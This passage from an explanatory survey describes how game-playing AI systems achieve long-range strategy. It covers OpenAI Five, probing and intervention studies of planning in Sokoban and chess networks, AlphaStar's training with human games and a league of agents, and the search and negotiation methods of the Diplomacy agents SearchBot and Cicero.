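One prediction did cover the entire match. Berner and colleagues added a small network that estimated the probability of winning, with no discount, and trained it by bootstrapping from the final result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss).

Most of the other predictors, including those for towers and the heroes' final wealth, trained without changing the network they read. Errors in the win prediction did adjust this main network, though with a very small weight. The agent's memory therefore received a training signal from the final result that, unlike its discounted rewards, did not fade with delay. This signal probably had little effect on how the agent played because its weight was so small.

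The estimates followed events in the first game against OG. They dropped after about five minutes, when the humans killed three of the agent's heroes in quick succession, and reached 95 per cent at about minute 18, after the agent's team had killed three human heroes in a row. To see how this ability developed, Berner and colleagues replayed the game to successive versions of the later agent, Rerun. Version 5,000 was still a weak player, but its estimates already reflected, to some extent, which situations led to a win. The estimates of later versions were closer to those of the agent that had played the match.

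Berner and colleagues also used the win predictor to choose OpenAI Five's team. Before a Dota 2 match, the two sides take turns picking heroes, and this choice affects their strategy throughout the game. OpenAI Five had trained only with random teams, so it had never learned to pick. At the start of a game, the two line-ups are the main thing that varies, so the predicted chance of winning serves as a rating of the match-up. Berner and colleagues computed this prediction for all 4,900,896 pairs of teams that the 17 available heroes allow. They then wrote a program that made each pick assuming the opponent would reply with the picks worst for OpenAI Five. After OG's first pick, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent.

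In the draft, OpenAI Five used an explicit search aimed at winning the match, but people wrote the search and the network only forecast the result. The forecast depended on how the agent itself played. The network rated the hero Earthshaker lower than human players do because the agent had trouble aiming one of the hero's abilities. A network can also estimate a 65 per cent chance of winning without representing a sequence of actions that would lead to the win.

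### Changing a plan in Sokoban

The clearest causal evidence comes from Sokoban, a much simpler game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban without a built-in model of the rules or a search procedure. Researchers call such agents model-free, and OpenAI Five was one too. The Sokoban network has a grid-shaped memory with a set of numbers for each square of the board, and it updates this memory several times before each move. Guez and colleagues argued from its behaviour that it planned. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the network's solve rate improved by 4.7 per cent when it received the first observation ten times, which gave it extra time to compute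 before moving. A planner should benefit from extra time, but some other mechanism could also produce such a gain.

Bush and colleagues therefore trained probes on the memory of a network of this type. The probes predicted, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They could also predict "never", so the predictions covered the rest of the level. Each probe read the memory for only one square and had just 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes performed far better than probes given the raw board instead.

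Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded routes became better predictions of what it later did.

They then wrote false information into the memory. They built levels with a short route and a long one, marked squares on the short route as "never", and added an arrow pointing down the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box, and repeated the tests with random changes of similar size:

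| Change to the memory | Success in layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using the probe's directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe's directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

When Bush and colleagues wrote a route into the agent's internal representations, the agent usually followed it, so the decoded plan helped determine its behaviour. Random changes also succeeded fairly often in most conditions, so the success rate of the written-in routes has to be compared with that of random changes. The agent's training history gave further support, because its ability to benefit from thinking time appeared together with these representations.

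Taufeeque and colleagues later found where a similar network stores its plan. Individual parts of the memory, which they call path channels, each directly represent moves in one direction. A high value on a square in the "right" channel for boxes means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels hold moves for about the next ten steps, and others hold predicted moves from then until the end of the level. The long-term channels allow plans to overlap. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the agent has made the first.

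When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. They also tried to change the agent's next action by altering its planned movements. This worked in 53.2 per cent of cases when they altered the channels for the agent's own movement, but in only 20.7 per cent when they based the changes on an earlier probe. The probe had relied partly on channels that only correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well while using parts of the network that don't cause it.

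The agent lost 0.1 of reward for every step in Sokoban, but the network's path channels don't give longer routes a lower value. The network usually takes the shorter route because its plans grow a few squares at a time, and the shorter one tends to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. A trained agent can therefore compare plans without using the weights in its training reward, even if both usually lead to the same choice.

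Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a mesa-optimiser, the AI safety term for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. But Sokoban is an easy game in which to find a plan, because the whole board is visible, there is no opponent, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Nobody has used similar interventions to show that OpenAI Five's memory contained a plan that the system followed.

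### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess adds an opponent. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but they used the network alone, which passes a position through 15 layers once and assigns a probability to each legal move. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them. Below, a "move" is one player's turn, so the third move is the second by the player who starts.

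Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered the best move. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the network while it processed the original. The square where a piece would land on the third move was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect among ordinary squares was equivalent, on average, to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

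Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carried information from the third move's square back to the first's. The connection is a single number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing it caused a drop at least as large as one from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe identified the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. The network therefore used information about a later move to choose the current one, at least in difficult puzzles that it solved. The researchers did not test whether it compared several lines of play.

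*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle, though the strength of the effect varied widely. The seventh move seemed close to the network's limit, and probes predicted it poorly, though better than chance. Cruz also found that disrupting the squares of one promising line often made the network switch to another, which suggests it considers alternatives. Probes could decode information about the opponent's replies, but changing the activations on those replies' squares had no clear direct effect on the chosen move.

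Seven moves is less than a tenth of a typical game of chess, so this is look-ahead within a tactical sequence rather than a plan for the game. The network's developers trained it to reproduce the move preferences of an engine that searched ahead. Each training example covered only the next move, but the engine's preferences already reflected later ones. A network can therefore learn to look ahead from examples that each cover a single decision, if something else looked ahead to produce them.

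Even a plan that affects a network's output may not decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined what the chess network would play if its calculation stopped at each successive layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the correct move but the final layer chose another. The tests of Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, which is the kind of choice that long-range strategy requires. The network played a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent of cases.

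Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. They adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had solved.

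## AlphaStar, rewarded for the win and guided by human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was trained with a reward horizon that covered the whole match. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the main reward was the result of the match, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. According to the paper's Methods section, this reward was not discounted (γ = 1), so that training would reflect the true goal of winning. AlphaStar is therefore not an example of an agent that learned long-range strategy from short-range rewards, although it is often listed as one alongside OpenAI Five.

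AlphaStar's training counted a win in full from the first move, so it cannot show what a short reward horizon allows. Even with such a reward, an agent has to come across a winning strategy before the reward can reinforce it, and AlphaStar's developers relied on human games for that.

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, soldiers and research. A player who loses every building loses the match. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A match lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. Spending on workers brings in more resources later but leaves fewer soldiers for now, so players constantly face the kind of trade-off that defines long-range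 strategy.

### What was short in AlphaStar's training

Although AlphaStar was rewarded for winning the match, each update used only short stretches of play. The machines that played the games sent sequences of observations, actions and rewards to a central learner, which computed each update from 512 such sequences. A value function trained by bootstrapping estimated the outcome of the rest of the match. The Methods section does not give the length of the sequences, but a later DeepMind paper suggests the scale. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) trained agents with a similar network on recorded human games. Some of these agents learned from stretches of 64 observations, about 34 seconds of an average 11-minute game.

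Those later agents did discount future rewards, which may add to the confusion. The discount factor was γ = 0.99995 per 45-millisecond game step, so a reward's weight halved with every delay of a little over ten minutes. At the start of an average game, the final result still had 47 per cent of its full weight.

AlphaStar's developers also changed how the agent assigned credit within a sequence. Suppose that an agent builds a second base, which is a good investment, and then throws the match away with a careless attack. A return based on the final result would count the loss against the second base as well. Vinyals and colleagues introduced an "upgoing" return that avoids this:

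- if the next action did at least as well as the value function expected, G = r + G′, where G′ is the upgoing return from the next step;
- otherwise, G = r + V(s′), the value function's estimate for the next situation.

The calculation uses what actually happened in the game for as long as play goes well. When the agent makes a mistake, it uses the estimate from that point on, so the mistake does not count against earlier decisions. In a test against fixed opponents, adding this rule raised the average win rate from 73 to 82 per cent.

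Giving the value function the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own during training had a larger effect. The policy never received the opponent's observations. When the value function was trained without them, the win rate in the same kind of test fell from 82 to 22 per cent. This makes sense because the value of building a second base depends on whether an enemy army is already on its way. Without that information, the value function gives noisy estimates, and training relies on those estimates to credit early decisions.

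### The agents of 2017 that never won

Two years earlier, DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, had tried standard reinforcement learning on StarCraft II without human games. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) tested three network designs against the game's easiest built-in opponent. For each design, they did 100 training runs with different settings, each lasting 600 million steps. Each update covered 40 steps, or about 14 seconds of play. None of the agents learned to win a game.

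When the match result was the only reward, the most successful agent learned to avoid losing by lifting its Terran buildings off the ground and flying them out of the enemy's reach until the 30-minute limit ended the game in a draw.

The other reward was the change in the game's running score, which adds up a player's current resources, researched upgrades, and living units and buildings. Mining raises the score and losing units lowers it, but turning resources into a soldier leaves it unchanged. Most agents learned to leave their first workers mining and to build nothing. This was short-sighted even for raising the score, since more workers would have mined more. Unlike OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and towers, this reward did not lead agents towards winning, although it also came throughout the game.

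In smaller tasks, the agents could learn to fight when rewards came within seconds, but they rarely completed a chain of preparations that led to a reward. In one task, the agent fought a series of battles with a few soldiers, and the trained agents averaged about 100 points, compared with 41 for a novice human player. In another, the agent earned a reward for every soldier it produced, which required gathering resources, building supply depots, building barracks and then training the soldiers. The novice averaged 138 and the best trained agent averaged 6, while picking the best of many randomly initialised networks gave 8.

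A longer reward horizon would not have solved this. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that already fights well with ground units. If it tries flying units, it will at first build and use them badly, so it will lose more often and training will steer it back to ground units. To discover that flying units are worth having, it would have to carry out, by chance, a precise sequence of instructions over thousands of steps.

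### Strategy copied from human games

AlphaStar's training therefore began with imitation. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network to predict each player's next action in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22 per cent. They trained it further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting agents ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

Imitation has no reward horizon. A network that copies human decisions one at a time also copies the preparations they make up, even for events minutes away. Similarly, the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to look ahead from an engine's move preferences.

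Such a network does not need to remember what it was doing. Mathieu and colleagues compared imitation agents with different kinds of memory. Against a strong built-in opponent, an agent without memory won 84 per cent of its games, and one with the type of memory AlphaStar used won 70 per cent. An agent with a more modern type of memory won 89 per cent, but only after twice as much training. As with OpenAI Five, the agent can see much of what it would otherwise have to remember, because its buildings and workers show how far a build-up has got.

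The main strategic decisions are rare in the recorded games, however. A Zerg player has to upgrade the main building, the Hatchery, to a Lair to unlock stronger units, and may do so once in thousands of steps. In *TStarBot-X*, a project to rebuild AlphaStar on a smaller scale at the Chinese company Tencent, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that plain imitation worked poorly. Showing the network rare types of action more often and some routine ones less often raised its win rate against the game's "Elite" opponent from 68 to 85 per cent.

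#### The statistic z and the penalty for drifting

Human games also guided AlphaStar after the imitation stage. Vinyals and colleagues extracted a summary called z from each recorded game. It lists the build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed) and the units, buildings, upgrades and effects present during the game. The network received z as an input, so at its first action it could have information about the army that a human player had assembled much later in a game.

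During reinforcement learning, the main agents often trained with a z drawn at random from the human games and earned additional "pseudo-rewards" for following it. The pseudo-reward for the build order used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. The pseudo-rewards for the rest of z used Hamming distance, the number of entries in which two lists differ. Each type was active with a probability of 25 per cent and had its own value function. An agent could therefore earn reward for completing a long build-up before it had learned how to use it to win.

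Training also penalized the agents whenever their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It kept the agents using human strategies even when those strategies lost at first, the stage at which the agent in the flying-units example would have given up.

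Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data added, using one map, one pairing of races and a shortened training run. They rated agents on an Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player and a program that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
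| The same, with the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

For comparison, the game's "Very Easy" opponent scored 418 and its "Elite" opponent 603. An agent with an undiscounted reward for winning and no human data was weaker than an opponent designed for beginners. Reinforcement learning raised the imitation agent's score by only 84 points, and adding the penalty that kept the agent close to human play raised it by another 380. All the reinforcement learning runs had the same reward horizon, so its length cannot explain these differences.

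The run without human data might have improved with far more training, and later agents for Generals.io and Stratego succeeded without human games, so the test does not show that human data is necessary. In AlphaStar, imitation provided workable strategies for a whole match, and reinforcement learning made them much stronger. On a different Elo scale, Mathieu and colleagues rated the original imitation agents at 1,545 and the final AlphaStar at 2,968.

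### A league of opponents

What an agent learns from winning also depends on its opponents. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent in ordinary self-play may keep switching between them without improving. Vinyals and colleagues found about three million such cycles among the players that AlphaStar's training produced, counting only those in which each player beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games.

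The mix of opponents matters for long-range strategy because a slow build-up can succeed only if the agent survives early attacks. If its opponents never attack early, the agent may learn to neglect its defences, and if they rely only on early attacks, it has little reason to learn the later game.

Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained a league of 12 agents with different tasks. Three main agents, one for each race, had to do well against everyone. They played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and most of the others against saved copies from earlier in training. They met difficult opponents more often, with a weight of

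(1 − x)ᵖ,

where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p is a positive number. With p = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.01. The agent would play the harder opponent 25 times as often.

The other nine agents searched for weaknesses. Three "main exploiters" trained only to beat the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no agent in the league could counter. Exploiters occasionally restarted from the imitation network, which led them to new lines of attack. DeepMind (2019) stresses that the league started only with agents trained on human games, so every strategy in it developed from human play. Over 44 days, the league grew to almost 900 saved players.

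In the same simplified setting, the researchers added the exploiters one type at a time. They rated the main agents and measured how well each league as a whole did against the others when both sides could choose their best mix of players.

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
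| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters improved the main agents by 284 points, twice as much as z had. They improved the league as a whole even more, making it much harder to exploit. Playing against past versions reduced forgetting. Plain self-play produced an agent rated almost as highly as one that also played its past versions (1,519 compared with 1,540), but the self-play agent's win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the other agent.

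#### A smaller league that fell back on early attacks

TStarBot-X tested AlphaStar's approach at a smaller scale. Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's rewards, including γ = 1, and began with human games, but their system processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed and played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. When they set up a league like AlphaStar's, with one main agent and four exploiters, the agents improved but their strategies became less varied. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks.

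A reward for the final result, with no discount, led to a strategy that ended the game early. The agents were maximising their chance of beating the opponents they met, and an early attack was enough for that. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little. The exploiters were reset to the imitation network before they could become strong, so no opponent forced the main agent to learn another strategy.

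Most of their remedies brought in more human knowledge. They trained six additional imitation networks, each on games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and started exploiters from them. Exploiters could also continue from earlier successes instead of starting again. They used six hand-written rules to teach the main agent some basic responses, such as upgrading to a Lair after seeing the opponent do so. In the last 15 days of training, they added a penalty that kept each agent close to its version from about 12 hours earlier during the first four minutes of a game.

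After 57 days of training, the main agent won all 24 games against two players from the Master league, the second-highest on the official server. Against two from the highest league, Grandmaster, it won 11 out of 12. These results are less impressive than they look, because both Master players specialised in other races and had to play Zerg. In about half its games, the agent also received a z from a strong human game. Still, Han and colleagues confirmed that AlphaStar's general approach works with far less computing power and that its success depends on a varied league, although they did not reproduce AlphaStar's results with its original recipe.

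### Strategy or fast hands

In its final test, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online server. It received no z in these games and had to choose its own strategy. Vinyals and colleagues estimated ratings of 6,275 for its Protoss agent, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three reached Grandmaster level and placed above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Dario Wünsch, a professional player known as TLO who worked on the project, had a rating of about 6,336. The final agents played only 30 games per race, and opponents had no chance to study them for weaknesses.

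But a program might reach a high rank without long-range strategy, because it can give orders faster and more precisely than a person and so win battles with a mediocre plan. Earlier StarCraft programs had issued tens of thousands of actions per minute or watched the entire map at once.

This objection is strongest against the first version DeepMind showed publicly. In December 2018, that version won all five games against Wünsch, who was not playing his usual race, and all five against another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It did not have to move a camera around the map as people do, and it could act more often than the final version. An early prototype that did use a camera lost a separate game to Komincz.

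The version that played on Battle.net had to use a camera and could carry out at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action, and observations were 370 milliseconds apart on average. Its peak action rates were well below those of human players. Wünsch, who is also an author of the paper, wrote that the agent's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman, and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once.

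These limits only partly answer the objection, because AlphaStar could still select any group of its units and give them an order in a single action, while a person has to select them first. Han and colleagues tested the difference with their own imitation agent. Only about half of its actions had an effect in the game when it had to select units in a separate step, compared with 80 to 85 per cent when it could combine the two steps, as AlphaStar did. At the same number of actions per minute, AlphaStar therefore had more useful control than a person would have.

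There are two better reasons to think that strategy contributed. First, the imitation agent that ranked above 84 per cent of players used the same interface and limits as the final agent, so the rise to 99.8 per cent must have come from what the agent learned. This could include better control of units as well as better strategy. Second, when Vinyals and colleagues varied the limit on actions during training, both stricter and looser limits made the agent weaker. If speed alone explained the agent's success, a looser limit should have helped. The researchers suggest that an agent allowed more actions focuses on refining small-scale fighting and learns fewer strategies.

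It is harder to establish how far ahead AlphaStar's strategy reached. Vinyals and colleagues did not measure how long its investments took to produce a benefit, and the recorded games suggest that its repertoire was sometimes narrow. Han and colleagues counted the units that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built on Battle.net. Against other Zerg players, it seems to have relied in every match on the same four units (Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens), all of which a player can produce without upgrading the Hatchery to a Lair. This may simply be a strong way to play that matchup, and the agent did build a few other units against the other two races. But against Zerg, it won without the later units, which need more resources and a longer build-up.

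## Diplomacy agents that search one turn at a time

AlphaStar chose each action without simulating its consequences. The strongest agents trained for the board game Diplomacy do run simulations, but they choose orders for only one turn at a time. They compare possible orders by estimating the final score each would lead to, so the phrase "turn-level objective" fits their search but not their goal.

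### Alliances that nobody can enforce

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power of the early twentieth century: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and can build more by capturing more centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright.

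A year in Diplomacy has two movement turns, in spring and autumn. *DipLLM* (2025), which presents a language model fine-tuned for the game, describes a retreat phase after each movement turn and a winter phase in which players add or remove units. On a movement turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water.

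The side with more support usually wins a contested region, and equal support usually leaves everyone where they were, so a player can make little progress alone. Before each movement turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, but their agreements aren't binding. "No-press" Diplomacy forbids messages, so players can signal their intentions only through their orders.

Forming an alliance in Diplomacy is a long-range decision. A player who trusts a neighbour's promise of peace can leave their shared border undefended and use the units that would have guarded it elsewhere for years, but the neighbour may attack on any turn.

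Most games end without an outright winner. Many of the experiments below then divide the score in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres:

score = C² / (sum of C² over all players).

If the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the leader holds 29 per cent of the centres but gets 100/238, or 42 per cent, of the score. The average score across the seven players is always 14.3 per cent, which is the baseline for the results.

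### From imitation to search

Philip Paquette and colleagues introduced DipNet, the first strong neural network for Diplomacy, in 2019. It learned to predict human orders from more than 150,000 games and played no-press Diplomacy without searching. The team also trained a version further with reinforcement learning, but the gain was small. In later tests, one copy of that version scored 18.9 per cent against six copies of the original.

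In 2020, Thomas Anthony and colleagues improved on DipNet with best-response policy iteration. Their agent sampled a limited number of orders from its policy, looked for a good response to what the other players might do, and used the results to improve the policy through self-play.

In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced SearchBot, an agent that searches during the game itself. It starts from a blueprint, a network trained to imitate the better players in 46,148 human games. The same network learned to estimate every player's final score from the board position. SearchBot was not trained with rewards, so it had no discount factor. Its value function was trained directly on the final results of human games, whether the end was one turn or many game years away.

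DORA, the agent in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), learned without human games. It treated each turn as a separate small game, in which the value of a position is what each player would get if everyone chose their orders well. It also used double oracle, which starts with a short list of possible orders and adds any that would do better against the current solution. This lets the agent consider more orders within a turn but doesn't make it look further ahead.

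*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents trained from scratch by self-play became superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several human players. In a balanced two-player contest, an unbeatable strategy is safe against anyone. With seven players, there can be many consistent ways to play, and an agent that has practised only with copies of itself may expect cooperation where people would attack.

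The no-press agent Diplodocus (2022) therefore learned through self-play with a penalty for moving away from human play, much as AlphaStar had. Cicero (Bakhtin et al.) used a similar penalty and also negotiated in English.

Cicero's value function shows most clearly that the reward horizon was not one turn. During self-play, training reduced the error

½ × (V(s) − Σ σ(a) V(s′))²,

where V(s) is the estimated final score from position s, σ(a) is the probability of a set of orders a by all the players, and s′ is the position that follows. This is bootstrapping, but the formula contains no discount factor. A centre that a player will hold at the end of 1908 counts as much in spring 1901 as it does on the last turn.

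### One turn, step by step

A player has on average 26 valid orders for each unit. With four units, that makes roughly 457,000 combinations, and the other six players are choosing at the same time. For each player, SearchBot considers only the combinations that are most likely under the blueprint, usually five per unit, so a player with four units has 20 candidates.

It then looks for an equilibrium among these candidates, meaning a set of choices from which no player would gain much by deviating alone. It does this with regret matching, which simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation, it takes what each candidate would have earned, subtracts what the player's current mix of candidates earned on average, and adds the result to that candidate's "regret". In the next simulation, the player chooses among the candidates with positive regret in proportion to that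 regret.

In this simplified example, France chooses between attacking and holding, and England may withdraw or defend. The values are invented and represent France's estimated share of the final score.

| Repetition | France's chance of attacking | England's sampled order | Value of attacking | Value of holding | Total regret for attacking | Total regret for holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
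| 1 | 50% | Withdraw | 0.24 | 0.18 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 100% | Defend | 0.12 | 0.18 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 50% | … | … | … | … | … |

In the first repetition, France's mix is worth 0.21 on average, so the regret for attacking rises by 0.03 and the regret for holding falls by 0.03. France therefore attacks with certainty in the second repetition. This time England defends, and the attack earns only 0.12. Holding would have earned 0.06 more, so the two regrets are now equal and France returns to an even mix. England's probabilities change in the same way, so each side keeps adjusting to the other. SearchBot also gives later repetitions more weight and draws its move from the final mix.

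The values in such a table come from simulating what happens after the orders. SearchBot lets the blueprint play all seven sides for another two or three movement turns, without searching for better orders, and then applies the value function to the resulting position. The simulated turns are a guess at how typical players would continue, and a single estimate of the final score covers the rest of the game.

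The agent may choose an order that gives up a centre now if the resulting position usually leads to a better final score. It doesn't need a plan for getting the centre back, and it repeats the calculation on the next turn.

### Longer simulations and better estimates

Adding one turn of search raised the score against six copies of DipNet from 20.2 per cent for the blueprint alone to 51.1 per cent for SearchBot. Even a search over only two candidates gave far better results than the blueprint. Gray and colleagues then entered SearchBot anonymously in 116 no-press games on a popular website, where it averaged 26.6 per cent and ranked 17th of 901 players.

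They also invited the two top finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. Each expert played alone against six copies of the same agent, and together they played 35 games against each agent. The experts averaged 39.1 per cent against DipNet, 22.5 per cent against the blueprint and 5.7 per cent against SearchBot. If SearchBot had a serious blind spot beyond the next turn, such players should have been able to exploit it over repeated games, though 35 games is a small sample and the experts could not negotiate.

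Looking further ahead added much less. Gray and colleagues found no improvement from simulating beyond three or four movement turns, or about two game years. Deeper search might still help, because only the first turn's orders were ever optimised. A true two-turn search would look for good replies to each outcome of the first turn, and Gray and colleagues thought that an efficient way to do this might bring substantial gains. The obstacle is the number of combinations. If each of seven players has 35 candidate sets of orders, there are about 64 billion combinations for one turn and about 4 × 10²¹ for two.

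Improving the estimate of the final score was more practical. Human games are a poor source for this estimate because each game provides only one result, which depends on much that happened after any given position. Bakhtin and colleagues had only about 100,000 such results. They tested how much self-play had helped by giving Cicero a value function trained only on human games and keeping the same one-turn search. The table below shows the score of a single agent against six others in simulated games.

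| Single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero with a value function from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero, neither sending messages nor using them to plan | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The second column, which shows scores against copies of Cicero, is the better guide because the imitation agents were easily won over by many friendly messages. A more talkative version of Cicero scored 50.4 per cent against the imitation agents. Against copies of Cicero, extra messages made almost no difference, but using the weaker value function cut the score by more than 40 per cent.

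A value function also contains assumptions about how players will behave later. Bakhtin and colleagues compared two agents, one whose value function assumed that players would coordinate their orders and one whose value function assumed that they would act independently. Against six agents that coordinated, the first scored 55 per cent and the second 47 per cent. In a group of agents that acted independently, the first scored 22 per cent and the second 26 per cent. These agents' long-range play thus depends on whether the later game resembles the one their value function learned from.

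### How planned orders steer Cicero's messages

Cicero had to choose its messages as well as its orders. Its language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, was trained on 12.9 million messages that people had exchanged in 40,408 games. On its own, such a model would produce typical Diplomacy conversation unconnected to Cicero's strategy. Cicero connected the two by giving the model a list of planned orders for itself and for the player it was writing to, which Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent.

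To form an intent, Cicero first predicts what the other players will do. An imitation network that reads the conversation supplies the orders people would probably give in that situation. The planning algorithm, piKL, then adjusts this prediction for self-interest. It assumes that each player tries to maximise

expected final score − λ × (distance from the imitation policy),

with the distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in AlphaStar's training. A large λ describes a player who does what people normally do after such a conversation, and a small λ describes one who takes any available advantage. Cicero allows for a range of types between the two. It has no separate test for whether a message is a lie, but a promise that would be costly to keep has less influence on its prediction.

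Cicero picks its own orders as the best response to these predictions. For the player it is messaging, it selects the plausible orders that would help Cicero most. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders, such as a request for support into a particular region. Other programs filter out messages that are nonsensical, contradict those orders or seem likely to harm Cicero's prospects. Cicero replans every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest orders when the turn ends.

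In one of the developers' examples, a conversation changes how much risk Cicero takes. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England and offers to end the fight so that it can concentrate on Italy. If England agrees, Cicero withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England responds with hostility, Cicero attacks and keeps its coast defended. If England agrees but demands that Cicero also leave two valuable regions, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place. In the first case, Cicero accepts a weaker defence now for freedom to fight elsewhere later, the kind of exchange long-range strategy involves. The example does not show how many turns pass before Cicero benefits.

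The plans behind the messages, called intents, run only from the current turn to the next movement turn, half a game year later. The planning algorithm chooses only the orders for the current turn. An imitation model fills in the rest by predicting what people would do, because the developers wanted to save time and considered precise plans for such an uncertain future less important.

Cicero could still talk about longer plans. In a test game with one of its developers, it played Austria and encouraged Italy to attack Turkey by sea, a well-known joint strategy that takes several turns. Its language model had been trained on messages in which many people proposed the same attack, and no part of Cicero had worked out the later turns, although Bakhtin and colleagues present the exchange as an alliance built through discussion of a longer-term strategy. The general-purpose language models in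 *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), by contrast, keep a written diary and a list of goals from one phase to the next.

### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Its opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. Negotiations lasted five minutes per turn, and no game continued past the game year 1908, which limited each game to 16 movement turns. Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament held within the league.

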